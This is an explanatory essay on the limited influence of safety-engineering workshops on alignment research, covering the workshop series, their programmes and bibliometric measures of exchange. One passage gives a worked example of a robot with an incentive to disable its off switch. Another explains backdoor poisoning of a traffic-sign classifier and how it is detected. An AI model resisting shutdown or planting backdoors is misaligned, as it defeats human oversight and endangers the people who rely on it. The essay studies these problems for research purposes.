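# Why safety workshops at engineering conferences seldom shaped the alignment research agenda

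## What are the two communities, and which workshops are in question?

Two groups of researchers work under the name "AI safety". One comes from safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in a system, reducing their risk and justifying the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Safety engineers have done this for decades with aircraft and power plants, and now do it with cars and robots that learn from data. The other works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, and is particularly concerned with very capable future systems.

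Since the late 2010s, researchers have discussed the safety of autonomous and learning systems at workshops attached to AI and engineering conferences, many of them run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Some alignment researchers helped to organise these workshops and published in them, but the workshops seem to have had little effect on which problems the alignment community worked on. How true that is, and why, depends largely on who belongs to each community and which workshops count.

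### Two kinds of safety problem

Assured autonomy is the branch of safety engineering that seeks evidence that autonomous systems, including those that learn, are safe to operate. At a workshop in October 2019, MIT computer scientist Howard Shrobe tentatively defined it as the expectation that a system entrusted with its own decisions will "with high probability do what is expected" (Computing Research Association [CRA], 2020). Engineers in this field try to show that failures are rare enough, and rarely try to prove that nothing will ever go wrong.

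Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its pedestrian detector is good enough. The hazard (a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions) is a moving car that has not detected a person in its path. Engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the car may drive itself, such as city streets in daylight below 50 km/h. They then set a requirement, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians at a distance that still leaves room to brake. They gather evidence from recorded footage, simulation and road tests, look for conditions in which the detector fails, and add protections such as a second type of sensor. Finally, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument that uses this evidence to show that the car is acceptably safe for this use in this setting.

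All of this gets harder when the car drives on an open road. The organisers of one vehicle-safety workshop described the difficulties in an outline on the website of TU Braunschweig, a German technical university. They pointed out that every type of sensor has physical limits, parts of any street are out of view, and designers seem unable to consider every relevant scenario in advance. They added that nobody had yet established how much risk society would accept.

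Alignment researchers start instead from the worry that the objective itself may be wrong. Their standard example is an agent that resists shutdown. Francis Rhys Ward's 2020 University of York blog post, *A tale of two research communities*, retells it with a robot whose goal is to get coffee, borrowing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and somebody presses its off switch on the way with probability *p*. If it leaves the switch alone, its average reward is 1 − *p*. If disabling the switch first reduces its reward by *c*, it gets 1 − *c*. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever *c* is smaller than *p*, even though its objective doesn't mention self-preservation.

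Nothing in this robot is broken, and it would pass any test of whether it can bring coffee. The research problem is to find a design or training method that gives an agent no incentive to disable its off switch. But a safety engineer could reasonably call a disabled off switch a hazard, so the two fields may be closer than the examples make them look.

### Two accounts of the divide

Two people with ties to both communities described the split in the summer of 2020. One was Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a large American research laboratory, who gave a talk that July for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that hosts discussions of emerging technology. Englander (2020) explained why the talk seemed necessary in *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, published on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post their work. AI safety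 researchers usually knew the related work in computer science and machine learning, Englander wrote, but many had never heard of a "much larger and more established" community known as assured autonomy, safety engineering, or testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Englander added that, until recently, neither community had much acknowledged the other's closely related work.

Englander thought the gap was closing, hence the words "until recently". According to the talk's abstract, AI safety researchers had begun with long-term risks from very advanced AI and had since taken on nearer applications, while assured autonomy had started to deal with AI-enabled systems. Englander credited part of the contact to joint workshops at major AI conferences. The workshops' sponsors included two organisations from the alignment side, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the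 University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

Ward's post followed a month later. Ward had worked at York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London. The post described two communities that used the phrase "AI safety". The first set safety requirements for current and near-term technology and generated evidence that a system met them. Ward placed York's programme there, along with an institute at Johns Hopkins and the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second, which Ward called the "AI safety/longtermist community", was newer and focused on transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its members worked at places like DeepMind, OpenAI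 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a key issue for them was how to get machines "to want to do what we want them to do". Ward thought each community could learn from the other.

These accounts are good evidence that people who crossed the divide could see it, but weaker evidence of its size. Neither author counted papers, people or citations, and Englander gave no figures for "much larger". The accounts are also not independent, since Ward pointed readers to a talk by Englander. Both authors wanted more contact between the fields, which gave them a reason to notice its absence. On the alignment side, Englander's post drew a single comment, about a puzzle in machine learning theory that the other speaker had raised, although the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, linked to the post.

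### What a workshop is

A workshop is a small meeting attached to a larger conference. In its call for proposals for the 2023 conference, AAAI described workshops as informal meetings of roughly 25 to 65 people, usually lasting a day. The workshop's organisers choose the format, papers and attendees. AAAI recommended workshops for exploratory research and for "bridging the gaps" between AI and other fields, which is what Englander and Ward were asking for.

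Main-track conference papers go through a slower, more selective process than workshop papers and appear in the conference's own proceedings. For AAAI's 2023 workshops, authors submitted by 4 November and were due to hear back on 18 November. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, for a main-conference track three years later, set a deadline of 1 August, a first round of rejections in September, a week in October for authors to answer reviewers, and final decisions on 8 November. By 2023, AAAI had also stopped publishing workshop papers and left organisers to find another outlet.

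Workshops therefore help researchers meet people from another field but bring them little prestige. They also compete with each other for attention. The safety workshop at the 2023 AAAI conference was one of 32 on the association's list. In 2025, AAAI introduced a special track on alignment at the main conference, with a separate issue of the proceedings.

### SafeAI and AISafety

The most important workshop series here is SafeAI, which met with the AAAI conference every year from 2019 to 2023. AAAI is a scientific society for AI research, and most of its members would not call themselves safety engineers, but SafeAI's organisers took an engineering approach. On the series' website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, they listed "AI safety engineering" first among its aims, ahead of ethically aligned design, regulation and standards.

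Five people edited the first volume, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019): Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, Richard Mallah of FLI, and John McDermid of York, the university that housed Ward's old programme, joined them for *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)* (2020). Mallah and McDermid were still among the editors of *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* (2023).

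So for most of SafeAI's life, its committee included someone from an organisation worried about extreme risks from AI and someone from the heart of British safety engineering. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the two communities never met. The organisers meant them to meet. In *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, their summary of the third edition, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) wrote that the field must bridge short-term and long-term perspectives. They included both systems for one application and general systems, which might bring unanticipated risks.

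Much the same people ran a sister series, AISafety, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The computer-science bibliography dblp, under *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, lists editions from 2019 to 2023, the last of them joint with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. Mallah, Huang, Chen and Hernández-Orallo edited all five. The series outlived SafeAI but was small by 2024. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that they accepted 8 of 11 submissions, whereas SafeAI had received 44 submissions in 2021.

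Because of the pandemic, four of the ten meetings the two series held between 2019 and 2023 were online, which did not help a format whose main advantage is informal conversation. SafeAI met online in 2021 and 2022, as *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2022)* (2022) confirms, and AISafety did in 2020 and 2021.

### The IEEE workshops

The workshops at IEEE conferences are more clearly part of engineering. Two of them meet at the International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks (DSN), which IEEE runs with the International Federation for Information Processing. Homa Alemzadeh and David Evans of the University of Virginia and Karthik Pattabiraman of the University of British Columbia organised the First International Workshop on Dependable and Secure Machine Learning (DSML) in 2018. They wanted to know, among other things, whether systems built on complex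 learned models could meet the requirements for safety-critical systems. The other workshop, SSIV, has covered the safety and security of intelligent vehicles since 2015. It is small, accepting five to nine papers in each of its first six years. In 2018 the two workshops held a joint panel on how people could come to trust self-driving cars.

Vehicle safety has its own workshops at IEEE's Intelligent Vehicles Symposium (IV) and its Intelligent Transportation Systems Conference (ITSC). The longest-running is "Ensuring and Validating Safety for Automated Vehicles", the source of the list of difficulties with open roads above. Marcus Nolte, Markus Maurer and others at TU Braunschweig organised it with colleagues from Stanford, Waterloo, KTH in Stockholm and Intel. About 40 people came on average, and participants commonly agreed that safety research was "still underrepresented" at their own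 conferences. Bowen Weng, now of Iowa State University, ran a companion series on testing, including the *2nd Workshop on Safety Testing and Validation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* at IV in Anchorage in June 2023. If these workshops struggled for attention among vehicle engineers, they probably got little from alignment researchers.

A group that included Michael Fisher of Manchester, Signe Redfield of the US Naval Research Laboratory and Dejanira Araiza-Illan of Johnson & Johnson organised meetings on verification at the two big robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS. The outline for the 2022 meeting at ICRA, *Workshop on the Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS)*, defines verification as compelling evidence that autonomous systems satisfy their requirements. Castillo-Effen, of SafeAI, spoke at the next meeting, *It Works Really Well!*, at IROS in 2023.

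Lanier Watkins of Johns Hopkins chaired another IEEE meeting, the 2020 Workshop on Assured Autonomous Systems (WAAS), with Shrobe as co-chair. Its call for papers included "AI Safety" as a heading. Two weeks before submissions closed, a notice on LessWrong, *Workshop on Assured Autonomous Systems (WAAS)* (2020), recommended the workshop to people interested in AI safety. LessWrong is a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers, so the notice is evidence that someone tried to make contact with them, but it doesn't show who attended.

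| Series | Host | Editions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI | AAAI | Honolulu, 27 January 2019; New York, 7 February 2020; online, 8 February 2021; online, 28 February 2022; Washington DC, 13–14 February 2023 | Espinoza and colleagues; *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2022)*; *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* |
| AISafety | IJCAI | Macao, 11–12 August 2019; online, January 2021 (the 2020 edition); online, August 2021; Vienna, 24–25 July 2022; Macao, 21–22 August 2023; Jeju, 4 August 2024 | dblp; Pedroza and colleagues |
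| Dependable and Secure Machine Learning | DSN | First in Luxembourg, 25 June 2018; still running in 2026 | DSML; DSML |
| Safety and Security of Intelligent Vehicles | DSN | Yearly from 2015 to 2020, and later | SSIV |
| Ensuring and Validating Safety for Automated Vehicles | ITSC, then IV | ITSC 2018; IV 2019 to 2023 | TU Braunschweig |
| Verification of Autonomous Systems | ICRA and IROS | ICRA 2016; IROS 2017; ICRA 2018; ICRA 2022; IROS 2023 | IROS |
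| Assured Autonomous Systems | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Online, 2020 | WAAS |

Several of these series have since turned to the kind of AI that alignment researchers study. The 2026 edition of the dependable machine learning workshop covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. *AI and the verification of autonomous systems* (Leahy, Olszewska and colleagues, 2026) proposed covering foundation models for robots at IROS that autumn.

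### What would count as shaping an agenda

A workshop shapes a research agenda when other researchers adopt its problems, methods or standards of evidence. A workshop paper would have done this if, for example, an alignment team had read about a failure in it and tried to fix the same failure in language models, or had used its technique for finding hazards. It would also have done this if an AI company had begun to require, before releasing a model, the kind of safety case the paper described.

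Some things that look like influence fail this test. A shared organiser makes exchange possible but does not show that any took place. A citation may be a courtesy in a list of related work. Two fields can arrive at the same idea separately. An alignment researcher can also learn about safety cases from a textbook or a new colleague, in which case safety engineering had an influence but the workshops did not. When alignment researchers presented their own problems at SafeAI, they brought ideas into the workshop, but the test concerns what alignment research took from it.

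## What was presented at the workshops, and who took part?

SafeAI's organisers wanted to bring alignment researchers and safety engineers together, and they published enough of their programmes for readers to check whether both groups took part. In their *Call for Contributions* for the first meeting, in 2019, they asked for work connecting short-term with long-term issues and industry with academia. About a third of their 18 suggested topics came from alignment research. These included corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it), scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't check in full), and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Another was reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective while defeating its purpose. Most of the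 other topics, such as runtime monitoring and certification, would have been familiar to safety engineers.

The organisers kept this aim in later years. In their opening slides for *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned that with such a mixed audience it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today", and asked people to be constructive.

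CSER, one of the co-organisers, took part for a slightly different reason. According to CSER's *SafeAI 2019*, such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give safety researchers somewhere to publish. So CSER mainly hoped that safety ideas would spread into AI research. By that standard, it would not have been a failure if alignment researchers learned little from the engineers they met.

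### The 2019 programme

The first SafeAI had 22 papers. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists one invited talk, nine posters, and 12 papers in five sessions:

- Safe planning and operation of autonomous systems (3 papers)
- New paradigms in AI and AGI safety (2)
- Safety in automated driving (2)
- Safety-related AI requirements and characteristics (2)
- Adversarial machine learning (3)

Both communities could have found familiar work in the program. In the driving session, Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik presented "How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?", while Lê Nguyên Hoang's paper in the AGI session was about "robust end-to-end alignment". The session on autonomous systems was more mixed, with one paper each on robot motion planning, negative side effects and agents that people can safely interrupt. One keynote speaker, Sandeep Neema of DARPA, spoke on assured autonomy.

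Alignment also had more than a token presence. The candidates for the best paper award included Peter Eckersley's invited talk, subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function", and a survey by four researchers from Valencia and Cambridge, two of them SafeAI organisers. But some topics in the call attracted little or no work. No title mentioned corrigibility or scalable oversight, and the closest to reward hacking was probably a poster on addictive behaviour in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

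### How the mix changed

dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* lists 26 items in that year's proceedings, and its *SafeAI@AAAI 2023* lists 28. The 2022 items are 14 session papers, 10 posters and 2 descriptions of research programmes that had special sessions.

The table below sorts all of these by title, counting each item once. A title counts as alignment if it concerns an AI system's objectives or values, how the system learns what people want, its side effects, its manipulation of people, whether people can stop it, cooperation between AI agents, or AGI. Titles that could reasonably go either way count as alignment. Other doubtful cases are classified by the session's heading or description. The last column applies the same rule to WAAS, the IEEE workshop on assured autonomous systems.

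| Topic | SafeAI 2019 | SafeAI 2022 | SafeAI 2023 | WAAS 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance, testing and safety-critical applications | 5 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Robustness, uncertainty and security | 6 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| Safe learning and planning | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness, interpretability and ethics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 26 | 28 | 15 |

Alignment's share of the items at SafeAI fell from 27% in 2019 to 15% in 2022 and 7% in 2023, even though the rule favours it. Of the four alignment items in 2022, only the one on manipulation of people's preferences is clearly about alignment. The others were about legal responsibility for side effects, cooperation between learning agents, and learning safety constraints from expert demonstrations. Both alignment items in 2023 were about learning rewards.

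These counts are rough, because titles can mislead and another reader could easily put two or three of them in different categories. For example, the rule puts the Valencia and Cambridge survey, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019), under assurance because of its session, but the survey started from the AI safety literature and used interruptibility as an example. The table also leaves out the 2020 and 2021 meetings, so the decline may not have been steady.

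The proceedings also omit some papers that were presented, including four listed in SafeAI's *Program* for 2022. According to EasyChair's *SafeAI 2022*, authors could opt out of the published volume, which may be why. One of the four, "Near-Term AI as an Existential Risk Factor", by Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, was among the workshop's papers most concerned with the long term. Including all four would bring the alignment count to 5 of 30 papers.

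Some invited speakers did address alignment. In 2022 Dori-Hacohen gave a talk on measuring misalignment between agents, and Roel Dobbe of TU Delft spoke on AI from the perspective of system safety. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists a panel on AGI and alignment with Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg. At the same meeting, Vincent Conitzer spoke on cooperative AI, and an engineer from Siemens described a project on driverless regional trains.

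So the organisers did present both perspectives, but by 2023 they relied on invitations for much of the long-term one, most likely because alignment researchers weren't submitting much. The committee accepted 28 of 48 submissions, so rejections probably don't explain most of the shortfall.

### An IEEE workshop without the alignment side

WAAS is a useful comparison to SafeAI because its organisers seem to have started from similar questions. Four of the eight topics under "AI Safety" in their call closely match questions in SafeAI's call from just over a year earlier, including how to engineer trusted AI software architectures and what industry's experience has been. They may have borrowed the wording. But they left out SafeAI's question about making systems "more ethically aligned" and included nothing on corrigibility, reward hacking or AGI.

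None of the 15 talks fit under alignment either. The first was a case study in verifying the safety of an unmanned underwater vehicle. Later speakers discussed privacy in networks of robots, ways to fool a system that identifies people by their walk, and ways to detect inputs unlike the training data. One talk, on an internet for smart cities, fits none of the groups well and is counted here as assurance. Eight of the 15 lead authors came from Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt University. The keynote speaker was again DARPA's Neema, who had worked at Vanderbilt before joining the agency.

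WAAS published titles, lead authors and its committee, but no list of attendees, so it is unclear whether the LessWrong notice worked. The committee came mostly from universities, NASA, the military and industry, and included nobody from CSER, FLI or the alignment teams at AI companies. One member, Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, later co-wrote three papers at SafeAI 2022, so the two workshops shared some people on the engineering side.

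A later IEEE meeting was similar. In October 2022, ISSRE, the IEEE's software reliability symposium, hosted a workshop on assured autonomy with 11 talks on subjects such as safety-critical machine learning and bugs in AI systems. One speaker asked whether anyone should use AI for "stochastic terrorism", but none of the talks' titles was about alignment.

### The alignment researchers who came

At SafeAI, by contrast, well-known alignment researchers took part in person. In 2023 Russell was on the programme committee as well as the panel, and wrote one of the papers with Peter Barnett, Rachel Freedman and Justin Svegliato. It was about reward learning from several teachers. In reward learning, a system infers what people want from their feedback instead of receiving a fixed objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote another paper that year, on adversarial attacks against reinforcement learning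 agents. He and Russell had earlier worked together on "The Off-Switch Game", a well-known analysis of when a machine would let people switch it off.

The sister workshop, AISafety, had some similar pairings. Its 2019 meeting in Macao included an invited talk by John McDermid and two co-authors on safety assurance for autonomous systems, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. "Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams", by Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg of DeepMind, was in the same programme, and dblp lists a session on autonomous vehicles right after the session with that paper.

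At SafeAI, speakers gave short talks, and then a discussant critiqued the session's papers and joined a debate with the authors and audience. In 2022, FLI's Richard Mallah was a discussant for the session on bias, fairness and value alignment, and chaired the one on safe reinforcement learning. McDermid chaired another session. Bucknall and John Burden of Cambridge were also discussants, and Burden had a poster with Barnett on cooperation between learning agents.

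That is good evidence of contact, and some of the contact lasted, since Barnett returned the next year with a different paper. But the alignment researchers mostly presented alignment problems, and the programmes don't show what, if anything, they learned from the workshops.

### Where the best paper's influence went

The 2019 best paper, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), proposed a way to find backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a neural network by tampering with its training data. It is a promising place to look for influence because many researchers have cited it and alignment researchers care about the same problem. Seven of its eight authors worked at IBM Research.

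Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly and passes the usual tests. But anyone who puts that sticker on a stop sign can make the network mistake it for a speed limit sign.

The method works because the network reaches the label "speed limit" in two different ways. It recognises a real speed limit sign by how the sign looks, and a poisoned image by the combination of a stop sign and a sticker. Chen and colleagues trained a network on the suspect data and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer (the numbers it computes just before its answer) for each training example. For each label, they compressed each example's activations to ten numbers and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to split the examples into two clusters. In their experiments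 on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned examples almost always ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

K-means produces two clusters even when all the data are clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either is poisoned. One way is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the examples left out. Let *l* be the number that get their original label, and *p* the number that get the most common other label. If *l*/*p* is below a threshold, which the researchers suggested setting at 1, the cluster is probably poisoned. For example, if the new network classifies 100 examples labeled as speed limits as 90 stop signs and 10 speed limits, the ratio is 10/90, or about 0.11. The defender can then correct the labels and continue training.

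AMiner, a Chinese academic search service, lists 741 citations for *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, unusually many for a workshop paper. It doesn't sort them by field, but the ones that are easy to trace come from machine learning security. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, covers the method among other defences. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) criticises it on the grounds that poisoned images often don't separate clearly from clean ones, and *PiDAn* (2022) discusses it alongside a rival detector. The method is still in use in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), which combines it with an older technique and by default ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of a class,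 to avoid false alarms on clean data.

IBM also released the method in its open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Another security library includes a version that credits "SafeAI@AAAI 2019", as documented in TrojanVision's *training_filtering*.

The most telling case on the alignment side is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda that covers alignment and other safety problems. Its section on backdoors recommends work on better detectors and on techniques for finding poisoned training data. The IBM team had built such tools, but the agenda doesn't cite them. It does cite the street-sign attack they had used as their main example, so both groups had read some of the same security research.

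Alignment researchers were also willing to cite engineering venues on this subject. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), another agenda, cites one backdoor detector from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and one from a computer vision conference. It also cites one from a workshop, but that workshop was at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

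The paper therefore seems to have influenced mainly machine learning security. A handful of examples can't rule out alignment papers among the other citations, and someone would have to sort all 741 to be sure. Even the security researchers may not have needed SafeAI to find the paper, because the IBM team had posted a preprint on 12 November 2018, eleven weeks before the workshop. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) cited that preprint for the method at an IEEE signal-processing workshop that October.

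## How can exchange between two research communities be measured?

Sorting all 741 citations of IBM's backdoor paper by field would show which researchers had noticed one workshop paper. Measuring exchange between two communities requires doing this for thousands of papers, which is the work of bibliometrics. A bibliometrician chooses a corpus (the set of papers or posts to count), labels each item as belonging to one field or the other, and counts the links between the two fields. There are several kinds of link, but the labelling often matters more than the choice of link.

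### Four kinds of link

The simplest link is a direct citation, in which one paper lists another among its references. If an alignment paper cites a SafeAI paper, its authors presumably knew of the SafeAI paper, so any influence ran from SafeAI to them. The other three kinds of link have no direction. But a direct citation doesn't show how the authors used the work. Some security researchers cited IBM's method to criticise it.

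Two works are co-cited when a later work cites both. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, proposed counting how often this happens. If ten surveys each cite both a paper on corrigibility and a paper on runtime monitoring, the pair has a co-citation count of ten. The survey authors evidently saw some connection between the papers, but the original authors may never have heard of each other.

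Bibliographic coupling links two papers that share references. Kessler (1963), in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, used it to sort a large set of papers into related groups. IBM's paper and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, for example, are coupled because both cite the street-sign attack. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) measures the strength of a link by dividing the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two reference lists' lengths. Two papers with 40 and 90 references, 6 of them in common, score 6/√(40 × 90) = 0.1.

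Coupling suits workshop papers better than co-citation does, because it covers papers that nobody has cited yet. A coupling link also stays fixed once both papers are published, whereas a co-citation count can keep changing, as *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out. But coupling is weak evidence of exchange, because alignment researchers and safety engineers who both read machine learning papers will share references even if they never read each other's work.

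Famous papers make this worse, since thousands of unrelated authors cite them. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, a map of the literature on extreme risks by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, gives a shared reference less weight the more documents cite it. A reference cited by 200 documents adds only 1/200 to the link between any two of those documents.

Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, use chance as the standard instead. They shuffle the references among the papers many times, keeping the length of every list and the popularity of every reference. They count a pair as close only if its similarity would be rare in the shuffled versions. They then do the same with the terms the papers use, and sort pairs into four types:

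| | Similar references | Different references |
|---|---|---|
| Similar topics | Consolidation | Convergence |
| Different topics | Branching | Detachment |

If alignment researchers and safety engineers had worked on the same problems without reading the same literature, many pairs of their papers should be classified as convergence. However, the method identifies topics by their words, so two papers that describe the same problem in different vocabularies could be classified as detachment, as if they were unrelated.

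Tests of which citation link works best have had mixed results. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) used systematic reviews as a benchmark for finding related papers. Co-citation did better than coupling or direct citation, and a combination of all three did better still. Earlier work that Aria and colleagues review found direct citation the most accurate of the three for sorting very large literatures into topics. But these tests checked whether a link finds papers on the same subject, so a measure can do well on them and still reveal little about who influenced whom.

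Co-authorship, the fourth kind of link, is the best evidence of contact because people who write a paper together have almost certainly exchanged ideas. Roytburg and Miller (2025) chose it over citations to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They argued that co-authorship shows direct engagement with another person's research, while citations are a noisy sign of how researchers received an idea.

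They also checked whether the divide could have arisen by chance. In one test, they kept the network of authors as it was but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. In another, they kept each author's number of links but randomly changed which authors were linked. If the real network is more divided than almost all of these randomized versions, chance is a poor explanation.

Co-authorship misses anyone who learns from a paper without working with its authors, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. It also doesn't show which co-author learned from the other. Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with only one paper in the corpus, which cut their network from 20,690 authors to 4,564. This is a reasonable way to study a field's core members, but it would be a poor way to study workshops, because it would exclude an engineer who met an alignment researcher at SafeAI, wrote one paper with them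 and returned to working on cars.

### Allowing for the size of each field

Raw citation counts can mislead because a larger field attracts more citations even when nobody prefers it. Fields also differ in how many references their papers include. *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024) reports that biomedical papers often have more than fifty references and mathematics papers fewer than twenty. Two simple formulas help with these problems.

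The first compares the number of citations from field A to field B with the number one would expect if A's authors had no preference:

observed-to-expected ratio = *C* / (*R* × *s*)

Here *C* is the number of references from A to B, *R* is the number of references from A to anything in the corpus, and *s* is B's share of all citations received in the corpus. A ratio of 1 means that A cites B about as often as expected from B's share, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as often.

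The second formula is the external–internal index:

index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

*E* is the number of references a field makes to the other field, and *I* is the number it makes to itself. The index is −1 if a field cites only itself and +1 if it cites only the other.

The following numbers are invented, to show how the formulas work:

| | To alignment | To engineering | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|
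| From alignment papers | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| From engineering papers | 200 | 3,300 | 3,500 |
| Total received | 5,100 | 3,400 | 8,500 |

Engineering receives 3,400 of the 8,500 citations, or 40%. If alignment papers cited both fields without preference, they would make 5,000 × 0.4 = 2,000 references to engineering. They make 100, a ratio of 100/2,000 = 0.05. Alignment receives the other 60%, so on the same assumption engineering papers would make 3,500 × 0.6 = 2,100 references to alignment. They make 200, a ratio of about 0.095. The indices are (100 − 4,900)/5,000 = −0.96 for alignment and (200 − 3,300)/3,500, or about −0.89, for engineering.

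Both fields mostly cite themselves. Engineering papers give 5.7% of their references to alignment, almost three times the 2% that alignment papers give to engineering. Part of this gap exists because alignment receives 60% of the citations. The ratio adjusts for that, and it shows that engineering papers are still about 1.9 times as likely to cite the other field as alignment papers are.

Influence runs from the cited paper to the citing one, so these invented figures would suggest that alignment had influenced engineering more than engineering had influenced alignment. Pooling both directions would hide this difference and show only that 300 of 8,500 references, or 3.5%, crossed between the fields. The figure for references from alignment papers, the lower of the two here, is the one that bears on whether engineering workshops shaped alignment research.

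The index is easier to calculate than the ratio but also easier to misread, because 0 isn't its neutral value. If everyone in the example cited without preference, alignment's index would be −0.2 and engineering's +0.2, because alignment is bigger. Studies of collaboration have the same problem, so *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) uses a related measure, Yule's Q, which takes group size into account.

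A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the gap is unusual either, since most fields cite themselves far more than chance would predict. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, calculated similar ratios for five parts of AI research, and machine learning papers cited each of the other four at 0.3 or less. It therefore makes sense to compare the ratio for alignment and safety engineering with the ratios for other neighbouring fields, and 0.05 would be low by that standard.

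But ratios from different studies are only roughly comparable. Li and colleagues based their expected numbers on each subfield's share of papers, whereas the formula above uses its share of citations received. Their method gives the same expected number in both directions even when one field has longer reference lists, so that field would look more open than it is.

A single paper can also distort small counts. In the invented example, one long survey by an engineer could account for 100 of the 200 references to alignment, and without it most of the asymmetry would disappear. It therefore helps to count both the references to the other field and the papers that make them.

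### Where the boundary goes

Suppose that 600 of the 4,900 references within alignment go to papers on neural-network verification, which means proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range. Someone could reasonably argue that proving a system meets its requirements is engineering, and reclassify these papers as engineering. To keep the sums simple, assume the verification papers cite nothing in the corpus and no engineering paper cites them.

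Alignment papers now make 700 references to engineering instead of 100. The cross-citation share rises from 2% to 14%, the index from −0.96 to −0.72, and the ratio from 0.05 to about 0.30. Alignment researchers appear to have gone from nearly ignoring engineering to citing it at a rate normal between subfields of AI, although none of them has read or cited anything new.

Bibliometricians can draw a field's boundary in several ways, and each can distort a study of two fields. One way is to search for key terms. Jehn and colleagues collected the 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They noted that much relevant work uses neither term. A safety engineer, for example, might write about rare but catastrophic failures without using either.

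They then discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, although they checked these by hand for anything important. They also dropped whole clusters that most of them judged irrelevant. That makes sense for mapping one field, but in a study of a gap between fields it would remove some of the best evidence of the gap, namely engineering papers that share no references with alignment research.

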